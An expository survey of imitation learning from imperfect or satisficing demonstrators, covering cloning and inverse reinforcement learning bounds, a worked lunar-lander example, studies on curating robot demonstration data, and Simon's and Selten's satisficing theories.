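# Satisficing demonstrators in imitation learning, and how a learner can exceed what it was shown

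## How machines learn from demonstrations

In imitation learning, a branch of machine learning, a system learns a task from recordings of a person or another system performing it. The person or system recorded is the *demonstrator*, each recording is a *demonstration*, and the system being trained is the *learner*. In *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) trace the field back to the late 1980s and to ALVINN, an early self-driving system that turned visual input directly into control commands.

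Imitation learning is now routine in robotics. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026), a review, describes it as a core part of training the very large models that turn images and verbal instructions into robot movements, often alongside reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from a numerical reward). In the usual arrangement for robots that handle objects, described in *EXIMO* (2026), human operators steer the robot remotely and the learner trains to match their motions. This is labor-intensive because people have to repeat the work for each new task and each new robot.

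Demonstrating a task can be easier than writing down what the machine should achieve and letting it search for a way. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives the example of highway driving. A driver keeps a safe distance, stays off the curb and away from pedestrians, holds a reasonable speed, perhaps prefers the middle lane, and avoids changing lanes too often. To specify the task, someone would have to give each of these an exact weight that sets how much it matters relative to the others. Abbeel and Ng could drive competently but doubted that they could supply the weights. They reported that in practice engineers adjust such a specification by hand until the behaviour looks right.

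### States, actions and costs

The basic terms can be illustrated with lunar lander, a standard test problem in which a small spacecraft descends towards a landing pad. A *state* describes the situation at one moment, here the craft's position, speed, tilt and rate of rotation. An *action* is what the controls do in that state, such as firing an engine. Each action leads to a new state, which may be partly random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. A *trajectory* is the whole sequence from start to finish, $\xi = (s_1, a_1, s_2, \dots, s_T)$, and a demonstration is a recorded trajectory. The learner has to produce a *policy*, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, which gives the probability of each action in each state.

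A *cost function* measures how bad a trajectory is. Many papers use a reward instead, which is a cost with its sign reversed. States, actions, transition rules and the cost function together make up a Markov decision process, the formal framework for nearly all work on imitation.

Costs usually come in parts. A *cost feature* is a measurable quantity of a trajectory of which less is better. For the lander, Shah, Agadakos and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing*, used quantities such as the squared horizontal distance from the pad, the squared velocities and the squared tilt, all of which come directly from the simulator's readings. The common assumption is that the total cost is a weighted sum of the features:

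$$\text{cost}_w(\xi) = \sum_k w_k f_k(\xi), \qquad f_k(\xi) = \sum_t f_k(s_t).$$

Here $f_k(s_t)$ is the value of feature $k$ at time $t$, and $w_k$ is its weight. The weights determine how the features trade off against each other. With a weight of 3 on distance and 1 on jerkiness, one unit of distance is as bad as three units of jerkiness. Since lower values are better for every feature, it is natural to make the weights zero or positive.

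Because the cost is linear in the features, a policy's expected cost is the same weighted sum applied to its expected features. Abbeel and Ng derived this result for rewards. Two policies that fly quite differently but produce the same expected features therefore have the same expected cost, whatever the weights are.

The learner receives the demonstrations and often the features. It may also have a simulator, or the real environment, in which to try out its own behaviour. It does not have the cost function, which in the linear case means it lacks the weights. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, work with a strict version of the problem, in which the learner cannot ask the demonstrator for more data during training and receives no reward signal. Some versions give the learner more information by having the demonstrator correct it in the states it reaches itself.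 Others provide less, because the recordings contain only the states and not the actions.

### Cloning, explaining and passing for the demonstrator

*Behavioural cloning* treats imitation as ordinary supervised learning. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, gives the procedure in a few lines: collect demonstrations, choose a form for the policy, choose a loss that measures prediction error, and adjust the policy's parameters until the loss is small. For a policy that outputs probabilities, the usual loss is

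$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)}\left[\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\right],$$

where the average runs over the recorded pairs of state and action and $\theta$ stands for the parameters. The loss falls as the policy gives more probability to what the demonstrator did. For the lander, this amounts to learning a table of situations and engine commands, with a neural network to fill the gaps between entries. No simulator is necessary, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) points out, and no cost function appears anywhere.

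This simple method has two weaknesses. The lander's own small errors can carry it into states that no demonstration covers. Demonstrators may also solve the same problem in different ways. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, give the example of a cup that one can pick up by the handle or by the rim. A policy that averages the two motions may fail to grasp the cup. Newer forms of cloning therefore learn a distribution of actions instead of a single best guess.

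*Inverse reinforcement learning* asks why the demonstrator behaved in this way. It estimates a cost or reward function that would explain the demonstrations and then optimises it. Ng and Russell posed the problem in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, as that of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Abbeel and Ng made a training loop out of it, and they asked a little less of the expert, who in their account tries to optimise the unknown reward "without necessarily succeeding". The loop goes as follows:

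1. Start with an arbitrary policy.
2. Find the weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. Use reinforcement learning to compute the best policy for those weights, and add it to the collection.
4. Repeat until no choice of weights puts the demonstrator more than a small margin ahead.

Searching for the widest margin is a way to choose among the many reward functions that explain the same behaviour. Algorithms of this family need some such rule because some of those functions are useless. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) note in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* that a reward of zero everywhere makes any set of demonstrations optimal.

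*Adversarial imitation* learns a policy without first inferring a cost function. Ho and Ermon objected that many inverse methods must solve a complete reinforcement learning problem in every iteration, and that they produce a cost function rather than a policy. Their alternative trains two models against each other, a policy and a *discriminator*. The discriminator takes a state and an action and estimates the probability $D(s,a)$ that the pair came from the demonstrator. The policy acts in the environment and, in the form that Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis give, receives the reward $-\log(1 - D(s,a))$, which rises with that estimate. The discriminator then retrains to detect any remaining differences. Ideally, training ends with a policy whose visited states and chosen actions are statistically indistinguishable from those in the demonstrations.

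This method can be classified in more than one way. Shah and colleagues discuss it under behavioural cloning, while Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis give it its own branch. In practice, cloning can run on a fixed file of recordings, whereas the adversarial learner has to act in the environment while it trains.

### Three ways to exceed a demonstrator

All of these methods aim to match the demonstrations. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis write that an imitation learner is generally not meant to outperform its expert, although they list exceptions and allow that optimising a recovered reward may produce something better. Most of the field assumes that the demonstrations almost minimise one fixed, unknown cost function (the *near-optimality assumption*). If that were true, a learner could improve on them only slightly.

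The assumption that demonstrators perform optimally is often doubtful. Machines can react faster and control movements more precisely than people. Brown and colleagues give the example of a non-expert who guides a robot by hand through a household chore and is unlikely to do it well. Ziebart, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) add in *Towards Uniformly Superhuman Autonomy via Subdominance Minimization* that even experts vary from one attempt to the next, partly because human movement is imprecise. A person may also settle for a landing that is good enough by their own standard. So there is often room to improve on the demonstrations, but "better than the demonstrator" can mean at least three things.

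A small example keeps them apart. It simplifies one that Shah and colleagues use for the lander. Score each landing on two cost features, its *offset* from the pad and its *roughness*, in arbitrary units. There are three demonstrations:

- A = (2, 4), close to the pad but fairly rough;
- B = (4, 2), smoother but further off;
- C = (6, 6), poor on both counts.

The learner can land with any non-negative offset and roughness that add up to at least 3, since a lower total is physically impossible. For example, it could land with an offset of 0 and a roughness of 3, or an offset of 3 and a roughness of 0.

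Suppose first that both features count equally, with a weight of 1 each. A and B then each have a cost of 6 and C has a cost of 12, for an average of 8. A learner *beats the average demonstration* if its cost is below 8. A landing at (3.5, 3.5) has a cost of 7, so it beats the average even though A and B are both better. A learner that copied A and B half the time each would have an average cost of 6 without ever landing better than either of them. When the quality of the demonstrations varies widely, beating the average is weak evidence of how the learner compares with the good ones.

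*Beating the best demonstration* means getting below 6 on the equal-weight scale. A landing at (3, 0) has a value of 3, which is half that of A or B and the lowest possible. Brown and colleagues aim to beat the best demonstration, and they report scores that are often more than twice its score. Such comparisons need a single scale, which in simulated tasks is the environment's own reward. The learner does not receive its score under that reward, called the *true return*. Researchers use the true return to evaluate the result and, in some experiments, to rank or select the demonstrations before training.

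But the person who flew A may not have given the two features equal weight. Say that this pilot minded offset nine times as much as roughness, and that the pilot who flew B had the opposite priorities. *Beating each demonstration on its own terms* means costing less than A by the weights behind A, less than B by the weights behind B, and less than C by the weights behind C, which can stay equal. The costs come out like this:

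| Landing (offset, roughness) | Equal weights (1, 1) | Weights behind A (9, 1) | Weights behind B (1, 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (2, 4) | 6 | 22 | 38 |
| B (4, 2) | 6 | 38 | 22 |
| C (6, 6) | 12 | 60 | 60 |
| Learner at (3.5, 3.5) | 7 | 35 | 35 |
| Learner at (3, 0) | 3 | 27 | 3 |
| Learner at (1.5, 1.5) | 3 | 15 | 15 |

No landing could improve on the one at (3, 0) at equal weights, but it now loses to A. Under the weights behind A, its penalty is 27, compared with 22 for A, because it comes down further from the pad and no amount of smoothness makes up for that. The landing at (1.5, 1.5) has the same total as (3, 0) at equal weights, and it beats each of the three demonstrations under the weights of the pilot who flew it.

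Ziebart and colleagues set this last standard, but their learner does not know the weights, which may differ from one demonstration to the next. It can be sure of meeting the standard only by being no worse than each demonstration on every feature. In the example, A limits the offset to 2 and B limits the roughness to 2. C adds no limit, since any landing that satisfies the other two is already far better than C. Landings such as (1.5, 1.5), (1, 2) and (2, 2) qualify, and they are also at least as good as the best demonstration under any one set of non-negative weights applied to all.

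Whether such landings exist depends on what the learner can physically do. If its lowest reachable total had been 5 instead of 3, a landing at (2.5, 2.5) would still have beaten the best demonstration at equal weights, with a total of 5 against 6. But no landing could have kept both offset and roughness down to 2.

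## What imitation achieves when the demonstrator is assumed near-optimal

Theoretical results bound how much worse a learner can perform than its demonstrator, but they do not compare the learner with the best possible behaviour. The near-optimality assumption supplies that comparison, because a learner that stays close to a near-optimal demonstrator is itself close to optimal. The same bounds hold when the demonstrator is mediocre, and the learner is then about as mediocre.

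### How far a clone can fall behind

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, review the classic bound for behavioural cloning before they improve on it. They do not assume that the demonstrator is optimal. To state the argument in terms of cost, let $J(\pi)$ be the expected total cost of a policy over a task of $H$ steps, and let every trajectory cost between 0 and $R$. Suppose that the demonstrator always takes the same action in the same state, and that the clone picks a different action with an average probability of $\varepsilon$ per step in the states that the demonstrator visits.

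Over $H$ steps, the probability that the clone departs from the demonstrator at least once is then at most $H\varepsilon$. Before the first departure the two trajectories are identical, and after it the clone can at worst run up the maximum cost. So

$$J(\pi_{\text{clone}}) - J(\pi_{\text{demo}}) \le R H \varepsilon.$$

If the learner can lose up to one unit at each step, $R$ equals $H$ and the bound is $\varepsilon H^2$. With an error rate of one in a thousand, the bound is 10 units out of a possible 100 for a 100-step task, and 40 out of 200 for a 200-step task. This quadratic growth is the usual formal account of compounding errors, where one mistake makes the next more likely.

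The same argument limits how much a clone can improve on the demonstrator. A clone that rarely departs from the demonstrator has few chances to do better, so its expected cost can be at most $RH\varepsilon$ lower than the demonstrator's, and a perfect clone's expected cost is exactly the same.

One remedy for compounding errors is DAgger (short for data aggregation), which keeps the demonstrator involved. As *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes it, the learner acts, the demonstrator supplies the correct action for the states the learner reached, and the learner retrains on the enlarged dataset. A smaller number $\mu$ can then replace $R$ in the bound, where $\mu$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately. An engine misfire high above the pad adds little because there is time to correct it, but the same misfire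 just above the ground may be fatal. When $\mu$ is small, the bound grows only in proportion to $H$. But because the corrections come from the demonstrator, DAgger leads towards the demonstrator's performance and not beyond it.

Foster and colleagues found that ordinary cloning often performs better than the classic bound implies. They analysed it with the logarithmic loss and compared whole trajectories instead of single steps. If the demonstrator is deterministic and follows the same rule at every step, and the learner can represent its policy, the gap is at most of the order of $R \log|\Pi| / n$, where $n$ is the number of demonstrations and $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate policies. The length of the task affects this bound only through $R$. In their tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not widen the gap once they had put the scores on a common scale.

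Human demonstrators are rarely so regular. If the demonstrator acts partly at random and each step costs up to one unit, the gap can in the worst case shrink no faster than $H/\sqrt{n}$, so halving it takes four times as many demonstrations. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) confirms this rate and describes a second source of error in systems that round continuous actions to a fixed set of values. This rounding error also grows in proportion to $H$, and more data cannot remove it.

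Imitation is harder when actions are continuous. A clone that can only switch an engine on or off has a fair chance of choosing exactly the right action, but one that sets a throttle will nearly always be slightly wrong. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that these small errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even when disturbances to the system die away by themselves and the expert is smooth and deterministic.

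The proof uses two systems, each with its own expert. Each expert stabilises its own system but would destabilise the other, and the learner cannot determine from the demonstrations which system it is in. Doing nothing would be safe in both systems but would imitate the expert poorly. A learner with a simple, smooth policy that imitates well therefore destabilises one system. The result covers every method that learns from the demonstrations alone, including inverse reinforcement learning without access to the environment.

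Learners can avoid the bound with more complicated policies. In Simchowitz and colleagues' simulations, plain cloning performed badly, while a diffusion policy, which generates actions by gradually removing noise, did better, especially when it committed to four or eight actions at a time. Plain cloning also works if the expert's trajectories are spread widely enough over the possible states, so some variation in the recordings is useful. If the system is unstable to begin with, no method that learns only from recordings can avoid exponential error in the worst case.

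*Higher-Order Action Supervision Makes A Strong Policy Class* (2026) separates this growth into the mismatch between learner and expert on the expert's own trajectory and an amplification factor, proportional to $e^{\beta t} - 1$, which comes from the dynamics and which the learner cannot change. The paper reduces the mismatch by training the learner to match both the expert's actions and the rate at which they change.

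All of this concerns a single demonstrator. If several people supply the recordings, the clone learns the mixture of habits in them. A clone of the three landings in the example would land like each of A, B and C a third of the time.

### Matching the average

Feature matching gives a guarantee of a different kind. Suppose that a policy $\hat\pi$ has the same expected cost features as the average of $N$ demonstrations $\tilde\xi_1, \dots, \tilde\xi_N$:

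$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[f_k(\xi)] = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N f_k(\tilde\xi_i) \quad \text{for every feature } k.$$

Multiplying each equation by its weight $w_k$ and adding the results gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\text{cost}_w(\xi)] = \sum_k w_k\, \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[f_k(\xi)] = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \text{cost}_w(\tilde\xi_i).$$

The learner has the same expected cost as the average demonstration under the demonstrator's true weights, even if it never learns those weights. This is a strong result when the demonstrations are all good.

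In the landing example, the average of A = (2, 4), B = (4, 2) and C = (6, 6) is (4, 4). A learner that matches this average has a cost of 8 at equal weights, which is the average of their costs. But it lands twice as far from the pad as A and just as roughly, and twice as roughly as B and just as far away. Either pilot could therefore reject it without knowing the other's priorities.

Adding a fourth landing at (12, 12) moves the average to (6, 6), which makes the learner's target as bad as C. This one poor recording raises the learner's expected total from 8 to 12, even though A and B are still in the data and the lander can still reach a total of 3.

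The derivation also requires the weights to be the same for every demonstration. If the pilots in the three original landings have the weights from the earlier example, (9, 1) for A, (1, 9) for B and equal weights for C, their landings cost 22, 22 and 12 by their own weights, an average of about 18.7. A learner that matches the average landing perfectly lands at (4, 4), which costs 40, 40 and 8 by the same weights. Its average cost is about 29.3, more than 50% higher than the pilots' average.

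A learner that knows lower is better for every feature can try to outperform the demonstrations rather than just match them. Ziebart and colleagues describe an earlier method by Syed and Schapire that looks for the policy with the largest advantage over the average demonstration under the worst possible weights. Given landings A, B and C, it would choose (1.5, 1.5), which is better than the average by 2.5 on each feature and also beats all three.

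The average still sets the target, however. Suppose the fourth landing is at (12, 4), far from the pad but no rougher than A. The average is then (6, 4), and the method would choose (2.5, 0.5), which is better than the average by 3.5 on both features. That landing is further from the pad than A, and under A's weights its cost is 23, compared with 22 for A. Ziebart and colleagues conclude that when demonstrations vary widely in quality, neither matching nor beating the average guarantees a good result relative to the best ones.

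### The Boltzmann model

Many different policies can have the same average features. Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning chooses among them by assuming a particular kind of noise. In its simplest form, for a system without random transitions, the demonstrator produces each trajectory with probability

$$P_w(\xi) = \frac{e^{-\text{cost}_w(\xi)}}{Z(w)},$$

where $Z(w)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. This is the *Boltzmann* model. Cheap trajectories are the most likely, and each additional unit of cost divides the probability by about 2.7. The demonstrator is thus near-optimal with occasional lapses, and large lapses are very rare.

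The learner picks the weights that make the recorded demonstrations most probable. To see what this involves, take the average log-probability of the demonstrations and differentiate it with respect to $w_k$:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial w_k}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \log P_w(\tilde\xi_i)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{P_w}[f_k(\xi)] - \frac{1}{N}\sum_i f_k(\tilde\xi_i).$$

At the best weights this is zero, which is the feature-matching condition again. The method is therefore also sensitive to averages, and a bad demonstration now distorts the estimated weights as well. The model gives a very costly trajectory almost no probability, so if one appears in the demonstrations, the learner can make it more probable only by lowering the weights on the features where it was bad.

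A simplified version of the example shows how large the effect is. If we ignore the physical limit on landings when fitting, and treat every non-negative pair of offset and roughness as equally common before costs are applied, each feature has an exponential distribution with a mean of $1/w_k$. Its best-fitting weight is then one divided by its average. For A, B and C, offset and roughness both average 4, so both weights are 1/4. Adding the landing at (12, 4) raises the average offset to 6 and leaves the average roughness at 4, so the weights become 1/6 and 1/4. One pilot's wide miss has made offset a third less important relative to roughness, although the other three landings haven't changed.

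Whether the learner can exceed the demonstrators depends on what it does next. If it draws trajectories from $P_w$, it reproduces their lapses along with their preferences and lands at (6, 4) on average. If it instead looks for the lowest-cost trajectory under the estimated weights, it leaves the lapses out. With weights of 1/6 and 1/4 and a lowest reachable total of 3, the lowest-cost landing is (3, 0), which costs 0.5, compared with about 1.33 for A and 1.17 for B. Ziebart and colleagues make the general point that optimising the learned cost can take the learner to a level that no demonstration reached.

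The improvement depends on how good the weights are. Before the extra landing was added, (1.5, 1.5) and (3, 0) were tied, but that outlier made the learner choose (3, 0), which is worse than A for a pilot who cares mainly about offset. Ziebart and colleagues found the same sensitivity in recordings of people pointing a computer cursor, where maximum entropy learning improved most sharply when they removed the first few of the slowest trials. Ranking the demonstrations or weighting them by confidence can also reduce the harm from outliers, but someone has to supply the rankings or confidence weights.

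More data does not solve the problem. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) studies a version of the method in which a temperature parameter sets how random the demonstrator is. Earlier work had shown that the error shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of demonstrations. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved that it shrinks like $1/n$ for rewards linear in the features, even if no reward in the chosen class explains the expert exactly. But one of the two errors they bound is the statistical distance between the expert's trajectories and the learner's, so more demonstrations bring the learner closer to everything the expert does, including the lapses. The other is the error in the reward weights. If no set of weights explains the demonstrations, the estimate settles on the best available fit, and poor demonstrations affect which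 weights fit best.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also proved that cloning by maximum likelihood is equivalent to inverse reinforcement learning with the class of rewards in which an action's reward is proportional to the logarithm of its probability.

### What mixed human data does to a clone

Much of the evidence on demonstration quality comes from robomimic, a set of robot manipulation tasks and recordings released with *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (2021). For each of several tasks, it includes 300 successful demonstrations by six operators. The dataset labels the two experienced operators Better, the two adequate ones Okay and the two inexperienced ones Worse.

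Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data*, used these recordings to work out how much data from worse operators is needed to match data from better ones. They trained clones on 12 to 100 demonstrations with different shares from the Better and Worse pairs, and repeated the main comparisons with 24 random seeds. In the Square task, a simulated arm must place a square nut on a rod. With a time limit of 25 seconds, a dataset from the Worse operators had to be 1.55 times as large as one from the Better operators to give the same success rate.

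Most of that difference came from slowness. With a 100-second limit, the ratio fell to 1.11. At 100 demonstrations, the longer limit raised the success rate of the Worse operators' clones from 35% to 52%, but that of the Better operators' clones only from 55% to 57%. The clones had copied their operators' pace. In attempts that needed only one grasp, the Worse operators took 1.74 times as long as the Better ones to get from grasp to success, and their clones took 1.95 times as long. In a second task, moving a can between bins, the longer limit reduced the ratio only from 1.88 to 1.61.

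Mixing the groups made the demonstrations less useful. If each demonstration had kept the value it had within its own group, a half-and-half dataset for Square would have needed to be 1.22 times as large as an all-Better one to match it. It actually needed to be 13% larger than that (95% interval 6% to 21%), and a longer time limit did not help. With 100 demonstrations and a limit of 100 seconds, clones of the mixture succeeded in 47% of attempts, compared with 52% for clones of the Worse operators alone. Guo and colleagues also found that, at 40 demonstrations, pooling the two Better operators gave worse results than using either one alone. So part of the harm comes from inconsistency between people, whatever their skill.

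If poor or inconsistent demonstrations do harm, removing them should help. Chen, Lessing and colleagues (2025), in *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience*, tested a method called Demo-SCORE, which lets the robot's own failures identify the demonstrations to drop:

1. Train a policy on all the demonstrations, which are all successful.
2. Run it at several stages of training and record which attempts succeed.
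3. Train a small classifier to predict success from the robot's state, and check it on attempts from a different stage.
4. Discard the demonstrations that the classifier scores below a threshold, and retrain.

Discarding some of the demonstrations raised average success from 79.9% to 94.4% on a simulated task with a square nut and peg. On four tasks with a real two-armed robot, it raised success by an average of almost 30 percentage points, over 30 trials per task. The discarded demonstrations often worked well for a person, so a demonstration can be near-optimal for a human and still be a poor one for the learner. For example, a person can pick up a marker pen by the edge of its cap, but the robot could not repeat that grasp reliably.

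*CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) directly estimated each demonstration's effect on the final success rate. It used influence functions, which approximate how a trained model would change if one training example counted for more or less. Filtering or selecting demonstrations this way improved success by 38% on a real knot-tying task. In another test, the robot had to tuck a box under a shelf-like receptacle. Two thirds of the demonstrations slid the box and the rest picked it up and placed it. When the experimenters changed the weight distribution inside the box, sliding stopped working and the original clone failed every time. After curation, the clone succeeded in 84% to 88% of attempts. Two other methods, which scored demonstrations for consistency, had favoured the sliding motions because they varied less.

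The benefit depended heavily on the task. In robomimic's two-armed Transport task, some demonstrations made the clone worse. In Square, removing almost any demonstration made the clone worse, while in a simple lifting task about 15% of the data was enough. The demonstrations with the best human quality labels did not always produce the best clones.

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CuraEval*, ran the most sceptical test. They compared several selection rules with random subsets of the same size and with the full set of 300 demonstrations, in a main series of 267 training runs. For a diffusion policy on Square, where the full dataset gave 79.7% success, the results included these:

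| Rule for choosing demonstrations | 75 kept | 150 kept | 225 kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 62.5% | 70.7% | 76.3% |
| Shortest first | 63.0% | 76.5% | 80.4% |
| Estimated influence on success | 62.8% | 77.2% | 82.0% |
| Contribution to variety | 41.7% | 68.5% | 77.0% |

Some selection rules, such as keeping the shortest half of the demonstrations, clearly beat random choice. After Xu and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons, no rule significantly beat using every demonstration. Real gains remain possible, because the interval for influence-based selection with 225 demonstrations runs from a loss of 1.5 points to a gain of 6.1. The rule that favoured variety did badly at the smallest size, where 51 of the 75 demonstrations it kept came from low-skill operators and only two from high-skill ones.

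Xu and colleagues also found that an apparent improvement could come from how the policies were tested. In their first analysis, they ran 50 trials at each stage of training and took the best result. Keeping only the shortest three quarters of the demonstrations then seemed to raise success from 76.7% to 86.7%. When they tested only the final policy, with 200 runs, the same training seeds gave 80.5% with all the demonstrations and 79.5% with the shortest three quarters. *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (2026) had reported consistent improvements from ranking demonstrations by the frequency content of their motion. Xu and colleagues showed that the score they evaluated from that paper stays the same when the recorded positions are shuffled, so it cannot distinguish smooth motion from jerky motion. On Square, it ranked the demonstrations almost exactly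 by length.

The large gains in Chen and colleagues' simulations are compatible with these null results. For the square nut, they combined a skilled person's recordings with scripted demonstrations that grasped the nut in other ways, and the clone could not perform all of these grasps reliably. Xu and colleagues used only the natural variation among operators, and Agia and colleagues had also found that almost every demonstration in the same Square recordings was useful. The evidence for curation is therefore strongest where the data contains a strategy that the learner cannot execute, and much weaker where some operators are simply less skilled.

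### When the assumption is harmless

If the aim is only to match the demonstrator, the demonstrator need not be optimal, since the bounds for cloning don't assume it. Matching people can be worthwhile in itself. Gao and colleagues point out that policies cloned from human recordings have solved tasks that the reinforcement learning methods in the same comparison could not.

The assumption also causes few problems when success is simple to define and the task leaves plenty of room for error. In the lifting task, a clone can learn from a mixed dataset because both good and bad demonstrations end with the object in the air. Large datasets may also help. *MimicGen* (2023) describes a system that turns a handful of human demonstrations into many synthetic ones. From ten demonstrations by an Okay or a Worse operator, it generated 1,000 for each version of the Square task. Clones trained on these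 did about as well as clones trained on data generated from a Better operator's demonstrations. This evidence covers one task and does not separate the effect of quantity from that of the generation process. Good data still matters for a model with experience of other tasks. Agia and colleagues found that a large pretrained robot model performed better after they curated the demonstrations for its final training.

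For inverse reinforcement learning, the near-optimality assumption is safest when the demonstrators share one set of priorities and their lapses are small and affect all features evenly. In the simplified landing model, lapses that raise the average offset and roughness by the same proportion shrink both weights by the same factor, so the optimal landing does not change.

The choice of measure can hide the remaining harm. With a 200-second limit on Square, Guo and colleagues could no longer clearly distinguish the value of Better and Worse demonstrations by success rate. But even at 100 seconds, clones of the Worse operators achieved 26% fewer successes per unit of working time.

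## The satisficing model of a demonstrator

Economists assumed near-optimal behaviour long before engineers did. In their theory, a rational person knows the alternatives, attaches a value to every possible outcome and picks the highest-ranked alternative. In 1955, Herbert Simon objected in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* that there was no evidence that people make such calculations when facing complex choices.

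Simon proposed a simpler procedure, in which the chooser divides outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory ones, examines the alternatives one at a time and takes the first that is satisfactory. In his example, a house seller regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. If the seller must answer each offer before the next one arrives, it makes sense to accept the first that reaches this price. Simon called the boundary between satisfactory and unsatisfactory outcomes the *aspiration level*, a term he took from psychology. He introduced the word *satisficing* a year later, in a paper on how an organism with very limited mental abilities could still meet its needs, according to the review *Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022).

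Looking for a good option instead of the best one can take far less work. Simon tried it on two chess positions. Eight moves by each player allow about $10^{24}$ legal variations, but a search for a clearly winning line examined fewer than 100 of them.

The aspiration level can change. Simon suggested that it rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are scarce, so someone who keeps failing to find one will eventually accept something. A more persistent chooser may keep the same standard and look for new alternatives. Artinger and Gigerenzer found this kind of adjustment among online used-car dealers, as Artinger and colleagues report. Nearly all the dealers started with a high price and lowered it at fixed intervals until the car sold. Two almost identical cars at one dealership could therefore have different prices because one had arrived earlier. Recordings of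 a single pilot might differ for a similar reason, if the pilot applies a stricter standard to the fiftieth landing than to the first.

### Several goals without weights

People often care about several things that they cannot measure on one scale. Simon mentions someone comparing two jobs by salary, climate, prestige and the pleasantness of the work. Simon proposed setting a separate aspiration level for each criterion and calling an option satisfactory only if it meets every level, so the chooser does not need to weight the criteria.

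The economist Reinhard Selten developed this idea into a step-by-step procedure. In *Aspiration Adaptation Theory*, Selten (1996) traces it to a paper that he and Sauermann published in 1962. In his lecture *Reaching Good Decisions without Utility and Probability Judgements*, Selten (2011) explains it with two goals, each with a ladder of possible levels. The decision maker starts with one level for each goal and finds out whether the combination is feasible. If it is, they raise the most urgent goal by one step, or the next most urgent if that step is impossible. If it is not, they lower one particular goal, called the retreat variable, until the combination becomes feasible. The process ends at a feasible combination that no single step can improve.

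In the landing example, suppose that a pilot can manage any landing whose offset and roughness total 6 or more, and adjusts the limit on each in steps of two. The pilot starts with a limit of 6 on each. Offset is more urgent at first, so the pilot tightens that limit to 4 and then to 2. Roughness then becomes more urgent, and the pilot tightens its limit to 4. Another step would bring the total down to 4, which the pilot can't manage, so the pilot stops at (2, 4), which is landing A. A pilot with the opposite priorities arrives at B, and neither pilot has compared a unit of offset with a unit of roughness.

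Landing C is harder to explain this way, because a pilot with the same ability could still tighten both limits and so would not stop at (6, 6). Simon's simpler satisficer might stop there if (6, 6) was the first landing that seemed good enough. The two theories therefore differ in how poor a satisficer's demonstration can be.

Selten and his colleagues tested the procedure with people who managed a simulated monopoly for fifty periods. Participants chose their own short-term goals, such as profit or brand awareness, and set a level for each. The software showed them whether the combination was feasible and whether they could improve it. In 92% of the periods, participants ended up with more than one goal. They mostly changed one level at a time in the predicted direction, and they acted on their plan when it was feasible and could not be improved. Agreement with the predictions remained high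 after Selten subtracted what chance would produce. But the software required participants to state goals and levels and showed them what was feasible, so the experiment is better evidence of how people adjust stated aspirations than of whether they form them unprompted.

The most successful participant earned more than 94% of the profit that full optimisation could have achieved. So a demonstrator can come close to the optimum without trying to find it.

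### Watching people search

Final choices alone reveal little about whether a person is satisficing, so a test has to observe the search itself. Dean's lecture slides *Search and Satisficing* (2017) explain that if people always search in the same order, satisficing makes the same predictions as choosing the best option. If the order can change, satisficing is compatible with any choices, because every option might have been good enough and the person might have taken whichever came first.

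Caplin, Dean and Martin (2011), in *Search and Satisficing*, found a way to do this, and concluded that most of their participants searched one option at a time and stopped at a satisfactory value. Each option was an amount of money written as a sum in words, such as "four plus eight minus four", so participants had to work out the sum to learn what the option was worth. The screen showed 10, 20 or 40 options, with either three or seven additions and subtractions in each.

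In an ordinary version of the task, with no time limit, 22 students failed to pick the most valuable option in almost 38% of rounds. The failure rate ranged from 7% when the options were ten simple sums to 65% when they were forty complicated ones. On average, the students' choices were worth 17% less than the best option available.

For the main experiment, with 76 participants, Caplin and colleagues changed the payment rule. Participants could switch their selection as often as they liked, and their payment depended on which option was selected at a random moment within 120 seconds. Because they did not know the moment in advance, they had an incentive to always keep the best option found so far selected. The record of their switches therefore shows which options they considered good enough to select but not good enough to stop searching.

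Two patterns supported satisficing. People nearly always switched to something more valuable: for almost 70% of them, more than nine in ten switches fitted this rule. They also tended to continue below a certain value and stop above it. Caplin and colleagues estimated these stopping levels for the 68 people whose switches fitted sequential search clearly better than random clicking would:

| Options on screen | Three operations per sum | Seven operations per sum |
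|---|---|---|
| 10 | $9.54 | $6.36 |
| 20 | $11.18 | $9.95 |
| 40 | $15.54 | $10.84 |

A single stopping level for each type of task correctly described about 86% of decisions to stop or continue when the sums were simple and 78% when they were complicated, compared with 50% for random stopping. It fitted some individuals badly. A fixed mental time limit could not explain the results, because people who found a valuable option right away stopped early, while those who switched many times took much longer.

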